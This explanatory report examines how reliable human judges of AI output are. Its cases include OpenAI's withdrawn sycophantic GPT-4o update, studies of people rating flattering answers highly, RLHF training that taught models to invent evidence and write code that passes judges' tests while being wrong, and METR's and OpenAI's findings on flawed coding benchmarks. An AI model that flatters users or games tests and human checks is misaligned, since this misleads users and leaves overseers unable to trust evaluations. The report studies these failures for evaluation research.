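The same check on AI answers gave a similar result. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. If each person has a settled preference and votes for it with probability q each time, then q² + (1 − q)² = 0.68, which gives q = 0.8. One vote in five would then go against the voter's settled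 preference, or somewhat fewer if some of the changed verdicts were ties. The sample is small, but people repeated their slight preferences less consistently, which matters when comparing close models because they presumably produce many slight preferences.

Random voting can't explain why general readers chose the prompted models' prose 57% of the time and trained writers only 27%, because it can pull a win rate towards 50% but not past it.

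The writers agreed with one another moderately about the quality of that prose, with a kappa of 0.41, while the general readers' kappa was 0.08, barely above chance. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the low figure to diverse tastes, but without repeat judgements, careless reading could explain it equally well. Averaging judgements improves reliability in either case. If kappa is treated as the correlation between two judges, the reliability of an average over n judges is nκ/(1 + (n − 1)κ), which is 0.62 for the 19 general readers who judged each pair and 0.68 for the three writers. The average judgement of enough general readers can therefore be almost as consistent as that of a few writers, even when the two groups prefer different passages.

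A person's judgements can also differ consistently from other people's because that person is mistaken. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) attributes errors in human labels to the difficulty of the item, the lasting tendencies of the person, and passing lapses such as those caused by tiredness. In one of its examples, an annotator without medical knowledge twice marks as false the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures. Repeat judgements would make this mistake look like a firmly held view.

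Organisers can separate mistakes from legitimate differences by asking people to explain their judgements. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled 500 items and explained each label. They then judged whether each explanation made sense, including their own, without seeing who had written it. An annotator who rejects their own earlier explanation has probably made a mistake, whereas an explanation that others accept for a label they didn't choose suggests a legitimate difference. The method would also suit judgements of AI answers. Others can accept that a reader prefers the shorter answer because they are in a hurry, but someone who prefers an answer because it cites a court case may change their mind on learning that the case does not exist.

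## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: testers' impressions against user approval

In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users in a small live trial liked it, but some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly wrong. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest.

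### How OpenAI made the decision

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, describes how the company reviewed the update before release:

- Offline tests, which cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good.
- Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. No test in the release process tracked sycophancy.
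- In hands-on testing (vibe checks), some experts said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.
- In an A/B test, a live trial that gives the new version to some users and the old one to others, users seemed to like the update. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag it. Some of them were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The update had good test results, and OpenAI chose to release it despite a few testers' vague doubts.

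*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, as reprinted in Khaleej Times, cites four employees who say users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off. The Decoder's summary says the team found HH too "sycophantic", which conflicts with OpenAI's account. But Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* attributes a similar description to the newspaper, so the word may not have been the testers' own. The difference matters because OpenAI could have checked a specific complaint about flattery before the release.

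The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's account doesn't give the number of testers or trial participants, but the participants almost certainly far outnumbered the testers, because the product had hundreds of millions of users. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely, but would not have shown whether they were getting better advice.

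### How training for approval can produce flattery

During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers using several reward signals and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, although each had looked beneficial on its own.

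An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks for comments on a poor business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

frank: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering answer scores higher if w, the weight of approval, is more than 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. Two changes that each add 20 percentage points to this weight would do harm only in combination.

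The live trial was a poor check on this kind of training because it measured approval too. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then counted thumbs-up ratings to see whether the model had improved. Translation systems that select their output with a metric have the same advantage. (In the same month, Meta was advertising a model it had tuned for leaderboard votes.)

The users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are also an unusual sample. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, can easily see why a frustrated user clicks thumbs-down, but wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up. He thinks OpenAI made a training and evaluation error and did not set out to build a flattering model.

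### Do people rate flattery as quality?

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) directly tested how people rate flattering answers. Their 2026 version in *Science* adds a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 participants.

In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o for eight rounds, then rated that version. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. The flattering version scored 0.46 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.27 to 0.66), or about 9%. Its users also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They left the conversation more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

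The width of the interval implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen rating of the flattering version would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the other version about 59% of the time. That win rate corresponds to a lead of more than 60 points on Arena's scale, while 41 points separated first place from 23rd on the late-2026 leaderboard. If flattery affected votes as strongly as it affected these ratings, it could easily outweigh the differences in ability between leading models.

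However, the experiment compared approval with condemnation, which is a more extreme contrast than most pairs of models offer. Some participants may have marked down the critical version as unfair, because nobody had established that they were in the wrong. The researchers did not include a neutral version, partly because they found that people often took neutral answers as approval. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy is running an experiment on how people respond to different levels of sycophancy, which could help fill this gap.

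The other two experiments avoid the problem of fairness. Participants imagined themselves as the person in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum, where users had judged that person to be in the wrong. They still rated answers that took the person's side higher for quality, by 0.64 points in one experiment and 0.90 in the other. Real models often take the user's side without special instructions. The 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested sided with the poster 51% of the time on average, across 2,000 posts where the forum had ruled against the poster.

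Asking users whether a model is flattering them may not help. In the 2025 paper, participants used terms such as "fair" and "objective" about as often for the flattering model as for the critical one. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, quoted by Lambert, suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Outside judges, like the Reddit users, have no stake in being told that the writer was right.

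### Confident wording and missed errors

Outside judges make other mistakes. In an older experiment, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told models to answer either cautiously or with authority. They hid these instructions from crowd workers, who marked whether each answer contained various kinds of error. The researchers also checked about 60 answers of each type themselves. These are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

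| Wording | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers ranked the three groups in the reverse order to the researchers. If they had missed the same share of errors in every group, they could still have identified the most accurate model. Instead, they would have rated a confident model above a more accurate one.

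The researchers' sample is small, and the difference between their own figures for cautious and assertive answers could be due to chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing for. But neither problem is likely to explain the 22-point gap between the two groups on assertive answers.

In a related experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowd workers agreed fairly well about factual errors (0.64 on a measure similar to kappa), but workers can also agree because they overlook the same errors. A separate group gave the same answers an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered this score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

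### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

If people approve of wrong answers that sound right, training a model on their approval may teach it to produce more of them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people are predicted to like.

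One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained one copy with a reward based on votes from Chatbot Arena, and another with one based on people's verdicts on similar arguments. They rewarded the second model, which wrote programs, for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people who check code tend to write simple tests.

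People then judged the models' answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an answer came from before or after training. The 35 judges of the reading task had three minutes per question. The ten programming students had ten minutes and could run the code. In this table, the last two columns give the share of wrong answers that the judges accepted as correct:

| Task | Source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
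|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading | Verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | Two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed, so a developer who looked only at approval would have wrongly concluded that the models had improved. When the reward was based on verdicts, the judges' overall error rate on the reading task rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

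The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the judges' own tests. One of its wrong programs passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's attempt had passed 58.3% of the full set but was easily rejected. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for correct answers, accuracy improved and the judges accepted far fewer wrong answers, so the problem came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

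The time limit probably increased the effect on the reading task. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which take roughly 15 minutes to read, so judges with three minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument. But ordinary users often spend even less time on an answer, and most have no answer key.

*The supply and demand of AI sycophancy* (Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran, 2026) describes a trial, registered in May, that could show whether people favour AI answers that agree with them because they like agreement or because they don't know the facts. Each participant answers 30 multiple-choice questions and, for each one, sees an AI answer that may agree or disagree with theirs and may be right or wrong. Participants rate the AI answers before and after they learn the correct one. If they still favour agreement once they know the facts, even expert users could reward flattery,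 but if they stop, better-informed raters would solve much of the problem.

### Hands-on testing as a method

OpenAI's hands-on testers are experienced model designers who talk to a new model at length and judge whether it seems helpful and respectful. They know the company's Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy. A tester can follow up an odd reply, push back, or notice over twenty messages that the model has agreed with everything. Testers don't need a list of faults to look for, so they can find faults that nobody has thought to measure.

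Testers can also easily miss a fault. If it appears in 2% of conversations, a tester who holds 50 conversations has a 64% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Five such testers have a 99% chance between them, if their conversations resemble those of ordinary users. But testers who work at an AI company may mostly ask about code, and sycophancy varies greatly by topic. Willison quotes a 2026 Anthropic study of conversations in which people sought personal guidance from Claude. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

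A person who is only forming an impression will also miss some faults. The GPT-4o testers could notice a change of tone, but they would not sense a problem with a well-argued wrong answer. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few examples can be misled, as the judges in their study were.

People doing hands-on testing usually know which version they are using, so their expectations can affect what they notice. They may see an improvement because they expect one, or dislike any change because they are used to the old version. OpenAI could reduce this bias by showing testers unlabelled pairs of conversations from the old and new versions.

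Testers who compare a model with its predecessor may also overlook faults that both versions share. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March 2025, before the update, OpenAI's leaders began to receive puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. According to The Decoder, the version that OpenAI restored had its own problems with sycophancy.

Willison thought that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automatic tests and the live trial over the testers. That judgement is easy to make now that we know the testers were right. Suppose a company plans 20 updates, two of which are bad, and its testers feel uneasy about both bad ones and six of the 18 good ones. Only two of their eight warnings would be correct, and acting on all of them would hold back three good updates for every bad one. OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers had doubts about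 updates that turned out well. Lambert notes that odd behaviour is common in new models and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong.

OpenAI could have treated the warning as a reason to investigate, delaying the update for a few days and asking the testers to find the conversations that bothered them. A short delay does little harm if the warning is false, and the examples might have shown what to test. If testers also wrote down their doubts before each release, the company could later check how often they had been right.

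### From an impression to a measurement

Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, describe an automatic way to turn a vague impression into a named difference between two models. They define a "vibe" as a scale on which people can see two texts differ, such as formal to friendly. The system works as follows:

1. A model reads small batches of prompts, each with an answer from both models, and proposes scales on which the answers differ.
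2. Two model judges decide which answer in each pair is higher on a scale. The score is 1 if it is model A's answer, −1 if it is model B's and 0 if there is no clear difference. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as 0.
3. The system drops scales on which the judges rarely agree (a kappa below 0.2) or on which the two models hardly differ (an average score within 0.05 of zero).
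4. It uses the remaining scores to predict which model wrote an answer and which answer people preferred.
5. It looks for new scales in the pairs where it failed to identify the model, and repeats the process.

Suppose the old and new versions of GPT-4o had answered the same 100 requests for advice. If the new version was more approving of the user's plan in 60 cases, less approving in 15 and about the same in 25, its average score would be (60 − 15)/100 = 0.45. The standard error is about 0.07, so the difference would be clear. The comparison would have turned "it feels off" into a claim that OpenAI could check. The minimum score of 0.05 is much less demanding, because a difference that small could easily be chance with 100 pairs.

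Dunlap and colleagues applied the method to Arena votes on Llama 3 70B, which had ranked close to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus despite lower benchmark scores. Llama was funnier, used more formatting and commented less on ethics, and voters tended to prefer answers with these traits. The scales identified which model had written an answer 80% of the time, but predicted the voter's choice only 61% of the time. A fixed list of ten common traits predicted votes about as well. Voters' preferences also varied by task. Answers with humour and emotional language tended to win on writing prompts and lose on science and coding prompts.

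The system can miss important differences. When the researchers compared its findings with those of 200 people who had studied answers by ChatGPT and by humans, it had found most of the same differences but missed that ChatGPT sometimes made up facts. Different runs can also produce different scales, and a trait that correlates with winning votes may not be the reason for the wins.

VibeCheck treats a trait as useful if it helps predict what users prefer, and GPT-4o's users probably preferred the flattery. The method could have shown that the new version was more approving, but someone at OpenAI would still have had to decide that this was bad.

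### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even subtle changes.

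Later figures suggest that OpenAI kept at least its promise to measure sycophancy, which its live trials had missed in April. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* lists preliminary results from live trials of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones, apparently compared with GPT-4o.

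How much these figures mean depends on what OpenAI counted. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers use the term for agreeing with false claims, for excessive praise and for holding back criticism, which makes results hard to compare. According to *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), earlier tests measured only agreement with users' stated beliefs. Such a test would miss a model that flatters users by contradicting them, for example by replying "You did what was right for you" to someone who says they may have done something wrong.

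The GPT-5 figures also can't show whether OpenAI would now delay a release because of its testers' doubts alone. The company can now measure sycophancy, but in April 2025 it had no test for the fault its testers were reacting to. It will face the same choice again when testers are uneasy about something else that nobody has measured.

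## Software maintainers reviewing code that passed its tests

Software maintainers, the developers who decide which changes enter a project, may turn down a change that passes every test. Most coding benchmarks rely on automated checks, in which a program runs the code and checks the result. Because such checks are possible, code seems to need human judges less than conversation does.

### How SWE-bench Verified scores a change

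SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of coding models. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes its 500 problems, which come from 12 open-source projects written in the Python language. Each problem began as an issue, a user's report of a bug or request for a feature, which the project's developers later resolved. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and edits the code. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen:

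- tests that failed before the developers' own fix and passed after it, to check that the change resolves the issue
- tests that passed both before and after the fix, to check that the change has not broken anything else

The model solves the problem only if its change passes every test in both sets. Suppose a function that calculates averages crashes when a list is empty. One model adds a line to handle empty lists. Another copies the whole function, adds the line to the copy and leaves the project with two versions to maintain. Both changes pass, but a maintainer would probably accept only the first.

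According to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), an experienced engineer could fix about 90% of the benchmark's problems in under an hour, and nearly half of the problems come from a single project, the web framework Django.

### What the maintainers reviewed

In March 2026, METR published *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, by Whitfill, Wu and colleagues. They recruited four active maintainers of projects in the benchmark, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes addressing 95 issues. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests, and the other 31 served as a check on the tests. The models that wrote the changes were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

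The maintainers worked as they normally do on the code-sharing site GitHub, but in private copies of the projects restored to their state at the time of each issue. METR told them that the changes had passed tests and that people had written some of the changes, but not which ones. It asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the models to write any. The maintainers did not have the automatic checks that usually run on a proposed change. They accepted each change or asked for revisions, gave their main reason, and estimated how close the change was to being acceptable.

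The models passed the tests on about 58% of the issues on average, but the maintainers would have merged (accepted into the project) changes for only about 23%, rejecting about 60% of the changes that had passed. This rejected share ranged from half to two thirds depending on the model, according to LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026).

METR sorted the rejections into three main groups:

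- **Code quality:** the change was wordy, badly styled or out of line with the project's standards.
- **Damage elsewhere:** the change broke other code in the project.
- **Core function:** the change did not properly resolve the issue or had bugs of its own.

Maintainers rarely rejected code for breaking something elsewhere, as Simon Ritter of the software company Azul pointed out to LeadDev. Failures of core function made up "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. These failures are the most damaging to the benchmark, because its tests are meant to catch them but were never designed to judge quality.

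The mix of reasons for rejection also changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers found more failures of core function among its passing changes. With Opus 4, the code for many problems went from failing the tests to passing them and being rejected only for quality. Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

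### Correcting for the reviewers' own noise

Maintainers disagree about what is good enough, and a strict one would reject some changes whoever wrote them. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 32 of them, about 68%. They usually thought the ones they rejected were close, since on average they rated the human changes 90% of the way to being acceptable.

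METR then divided each acceptance rate by the rate for human changes. If maintainers merge 34% of a model's changes, its corrected rate is 0.34 / 0.68 = 50%. All the human changes pass the automated tests, so the test scores stay the same. METR reports the gap between tests and maintainers before and after the correction, and the average rates below follow from those two gaps:

| | Tests | Maintainers | Gap |
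|---|---|---|---|
| Human changes | 100% | 68% | – |
| AI changes, uncorrected | 57.6% | 22.7% | 34.9 points |
| AI changes, corrected | 57.6% | 33.4% | 24.2 points |

After the correction, maintainers would accept about 58% of the AI changes that pass the tests (33.4 / 57.6). METR summarises this by saying that roughly half would not be merged.

Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI changes as often as good human ones, and that they never accept a bad change. If they also accepted 10% of bad changes, the share of test-passing AI changes that were good would be (0.394 − 0.1) / (0.68 − 0.1), or 51% instead of 58%. The calculation also assumes that every human change was good. Some were years old, and maintainers may have rejected them because the project's standards had risen. If so, part of the 32% rejection rate reflects real faults, and the correction overstates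 the share of good AI changes.

Recognizing whether a human or an AI wrote the code would instead make the models look worse by comparison. The human changes were already part of the maintainers' own projects, so a maintainer might have remembered one and approved it with little scrutiny. METR also acknowledges that AI code has patterns that could reveal its origin.

The baseline is also imprecise because it is based on 47 changes. Its standard error is about 7 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from 55% to 81%. Dividing by those two figures instead of 68% would put the gap between 16 and 30 points. METR's standard error for the gap, 2.7 points, does not include this uncertainty. Even so, the gap is much too large to be explained by the imprecise baseline.

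### Did the maintainers separate the models?

If maintainers accept fewer changes than pass the tests, a buyer should expect less from every model but may still choose the same model. The choice changes only if the maintainers rank the models differently. METR's data include a good case for checking this, because the three best models passed the tests on almost the same number of issues.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. For each model, it fitted a curve relating success rate to how long a person would need for the task, and found the task length at which the model would succeed half the time.

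| Model | Changes that passed | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

GPT-5 ranks second by the tests and joint last by the maintainers. Human judges are useful when scores are close because they can reveal differences like this, but the evidence for this one is weak. The benchmark covers a narrow range of task lengths, so METR had to extend the curves beyond the data, and METR considers only the overall drop in the horizons robust. The number of changes is also small. If maintainers accepted half of one model's 63 passing changes and a third of another's 61, the difference would be 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. That threshold should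 be higher when the two models compared are the most extreme pair out of five. The verdict on GPT-5's style also depends on the tastes of four people, and maintainers of other projects may care about different things.

METR is similarly cautious about the rate of progress. Corrected acceptance rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5). The difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR counted only models that had been the best available at release. In scikit-learn, the trend was reversed.

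Even if acceptance rates did rise more slowly than test scores, that would not show that the tests were becoming a worse guide. METR's figures imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and corrected acceptance rates by about 18. If maintainers had always accepted 58% of the changes that passed, their acceptance rate would have risen by 0.58 × 28, or about 16 points a year. The actual rise was close to that, so it gives no sign that newer models were getting better at passing tests without getting better at writing acceptable code.

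### First drafts and older models

The models had one attempt at each issue, while a human developer usually revises a change after a maintainer comments on it. The human changes in the baseline had already been through that process, so METR compared first drafts with finished work. METR thinks better instructions or feedback could fix many of the faults, and doesn't claim that the models were incapable of satisfying a maintainer. A company whose programmers routinely send drafts back would learn more from the total time needed to reach an acceptable version, which METR suggests measuring in a future study.

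Ritter objected that good style is a matter of the maintainer's opinion. The baseline partly addresses this, because maintainers applied the same opinions to the human changes. Maintainers' opinions also decide whether a project uses the code.

The models are also old by now; the newest dates from September 2025. According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, who worked on the study, thinks AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold shortfall soon disappears. For Sonnet 4.5, the two horizons differ about sixfold, which is 2.6 doublings, or 8 to 16 months at that pace. Current models may therefore satisfy maintainers on tasks as long as those on which Sonnet 4.5 could only satisfy the tests. But the gap between the two standards would remain if test results improved just as fast. As of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes*, its running list of smaller studies, listed no repeat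 of the study with newer models.

### Tests that reject good code

METR counted every change that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. To check this assumption, it had maintainers review the 31 failing changes, which covered 27 issues. For only one of those issues did they find a valid change that the tests had wrongly rejected.

A larger audit found many more faulty tests. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

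- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the solution. One imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for something the issue had not asked for. One problem describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

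This amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, even if all the problems OpenAI did not audit are sound. Brand and Denain had estimated 5 to 10% in 2025, after checking 40 problems that none of five leading systems could solve.

METR's one case in 27 is consistent with the audit. With so few issues, the true rate could be as high as about 19%, and a model's change can be wrong even when the test is unfair. At 19%, METR's corrected gap would shrink from 24 points to roughly 12.

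Faulty tests matter most near the top of the ranking. A model that failed all 82 problems and solved everything else would score 84%, and the best published score at the time of the audit was 80.9%. The order of the leading models could therefore depend on which of them solved the unfair problems. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that it considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added it in a later version. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or details of the issue for some problems, so those problems were probably in their training data.

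OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. If so, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. This is possible partly because some tests let incomplete fixes through. Human engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, while a review led by AI agents did so in 4.1%. Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

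Stricter tests alone do not solve the problem. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) examined 90 AI-written changes to Django that had passed SWE-bench Verified. A stricter set of tests had rejected 60 of them and accepted 30. AI agents and the researchers then checked each change. They judged eight of the 60 rejected changes to be correct. Seven of those eight had been rejected because a test required a detail such as a particular function name. Three of the 30 accepted changes were wrong because they failed on inputs that no test covered.

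### Writing the maintainers' standards into a benchmark

Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, has tried to combine tests with maintainers' judgement in a benchmark called FrontierCode. Its *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that more than 20 maintainers defined what counts as an acceptable change in their own projects, spending about 40 hours on each task. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark grades a change with hidden tests and with a rubric from the maintainers, which covers style and the project's conventions as well as correct behaviour. A change that fails an essential criterion scores zero.

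Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) applies stricter criteria to larger tasks, and the scores of current models are further apart than in the previous version:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |

Grok 4.7 was 6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on the old version and is 14 points behind on the new one. The maintainers' criteria may have exposed differences that ordinary tests miss, but the tasks also became harder, with 89% more lines of code in the average reference solution, and that alone could have spread the scores further apart. Scoring the same changes twice, once with the tests alone and once with the full rubric, could help separate these explanations. Reviews by maintainers who had not seen the rubric would show whether it leaves out anything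 they object to.

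## Professionals comparing finished work: GDPval and JudgmentBench

Unlike code, most office work has no automated tests. Only someone who knows the job can say whether a legal memo or a sales forecast is good enough to use. Two projects have asked such people to judge finished documents. In OpenAI's GDPval, professionals from 44 occupations compared AI work with a colleague's. In JudgmentBench, led by researchers at Stanford University, lawyers judged AI work both by comparison and by rubric, so the researchers could see which method worked better.

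### How GDPval collects verdicts

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, based on work they had done. OpenAI has released 220 of them, five per occupation, which would take a professional almost seven hours each on average. In one, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn notes and screenshots into a branded PDF guide to the club's reservations (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026 conference slides).

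A grader from the same occupation receives the request and the reference files, then ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a professional. Each model tried every task three times, and three graders compared each attempt with the professional's version, making nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so evaluating one model took roughly 2,000 hours of skilled work.

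Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the original study. Graders rated 47.6% of its work as at least as good as the professional's. OpenAI treats 50% on this measure as parity, which is slightly generous to the models because ties count as successes. Two equally good workers who tied 10% of the time would each win 45% of comparisons and score 55%.

The chance error is hard to estimate because the nine verdicts on each task share the same request and the same human version. If all 1,980 verdicts were independent, the standard error of a model's score would be 1.1 percentage points. If the nine verdicts on a task gave no more information than a single verdict, it would be 3.4 points. Under the 1.96 rule, two models' scores would have to differ by somewhere between 3 and 9 points, although comparing their results task by task could reduce this.

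### Agreement among the experts

OpenAI scores each verdict 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a win and a tie count as half agreement. Agreement averaged 71% between experts, and 66% between experts and an automated grader that OpenAI built from GPT-5.

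Neither figure is corrected for chance, so the automated grader may look closer to a second expert than it is. For a model that wins half its comparisons and never ties, the experts' agreement would be 21 percentage points above chance and the automated grader's would be 16, about three quarters as much.

Weak models make agreement between graders look better than it is. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, and two graders who each picked it at random 12.5% of the time, without opening the files, would agree 78% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for the less capable models. The experts must therefore have agreed less than 71% of the time on some of the better models, which buyers have the most trouble telling apart. The automated grader was also weaker on the work of OpenAI's capable models, perhaps because models tend to favour their own output.

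OpenAI also asked other experts to re-rate work on which GPT-5 had lost to the professional. A win rate counts all these losses equally, but the new ratings varied. In about 23% of them, the expert thought GPT-5's version was better. In about 29%, the expert judged it bad or worse, including about 3% of all the ratings in which it was judged catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. In the rest, nearly half, the expert found it usable but weaker than the professional's.

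### Reasons behind the verdicts

Graders also explained each choice in writing, and OpenAI sorted the explanations by the main reason for a loss. Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for the look of its documents and slides, and GPT-5 for accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they did not follow instructions. Responses from Gemini and Grok were often missing a promised file.

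These reasons are more useful to a buyer than the ranking. An accountant who will paste the figures into the firm's own template may be better off with GPT-5, even though Claude won more comparisons. The reasons also helped OpenAI find a fault it could fix, stray black squares in more than half of the PDFs GPT-5 produced. OpenAI gave the model a general instruction to turn its pages into images and inspect them before submitting. The squares disappeared, and GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 points, so part of Claude's lead was due to GPT-5's poor instructions.

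The comparison was only partly blind. OpenAI removed the models' names from file names but did not change the models' writing style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. Even if graders recognised some models this way, favouritism towards OpenAI is unlikely to explain the result, since a competitor's model came first. The models also ran under different conditions. OpenAI ran Claude through Anthropic's own app to use its file-creation feature, and gave its own models web search and a tool for running code. The app may be partly responsible for Claude's good layout.

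### What a few points are worth

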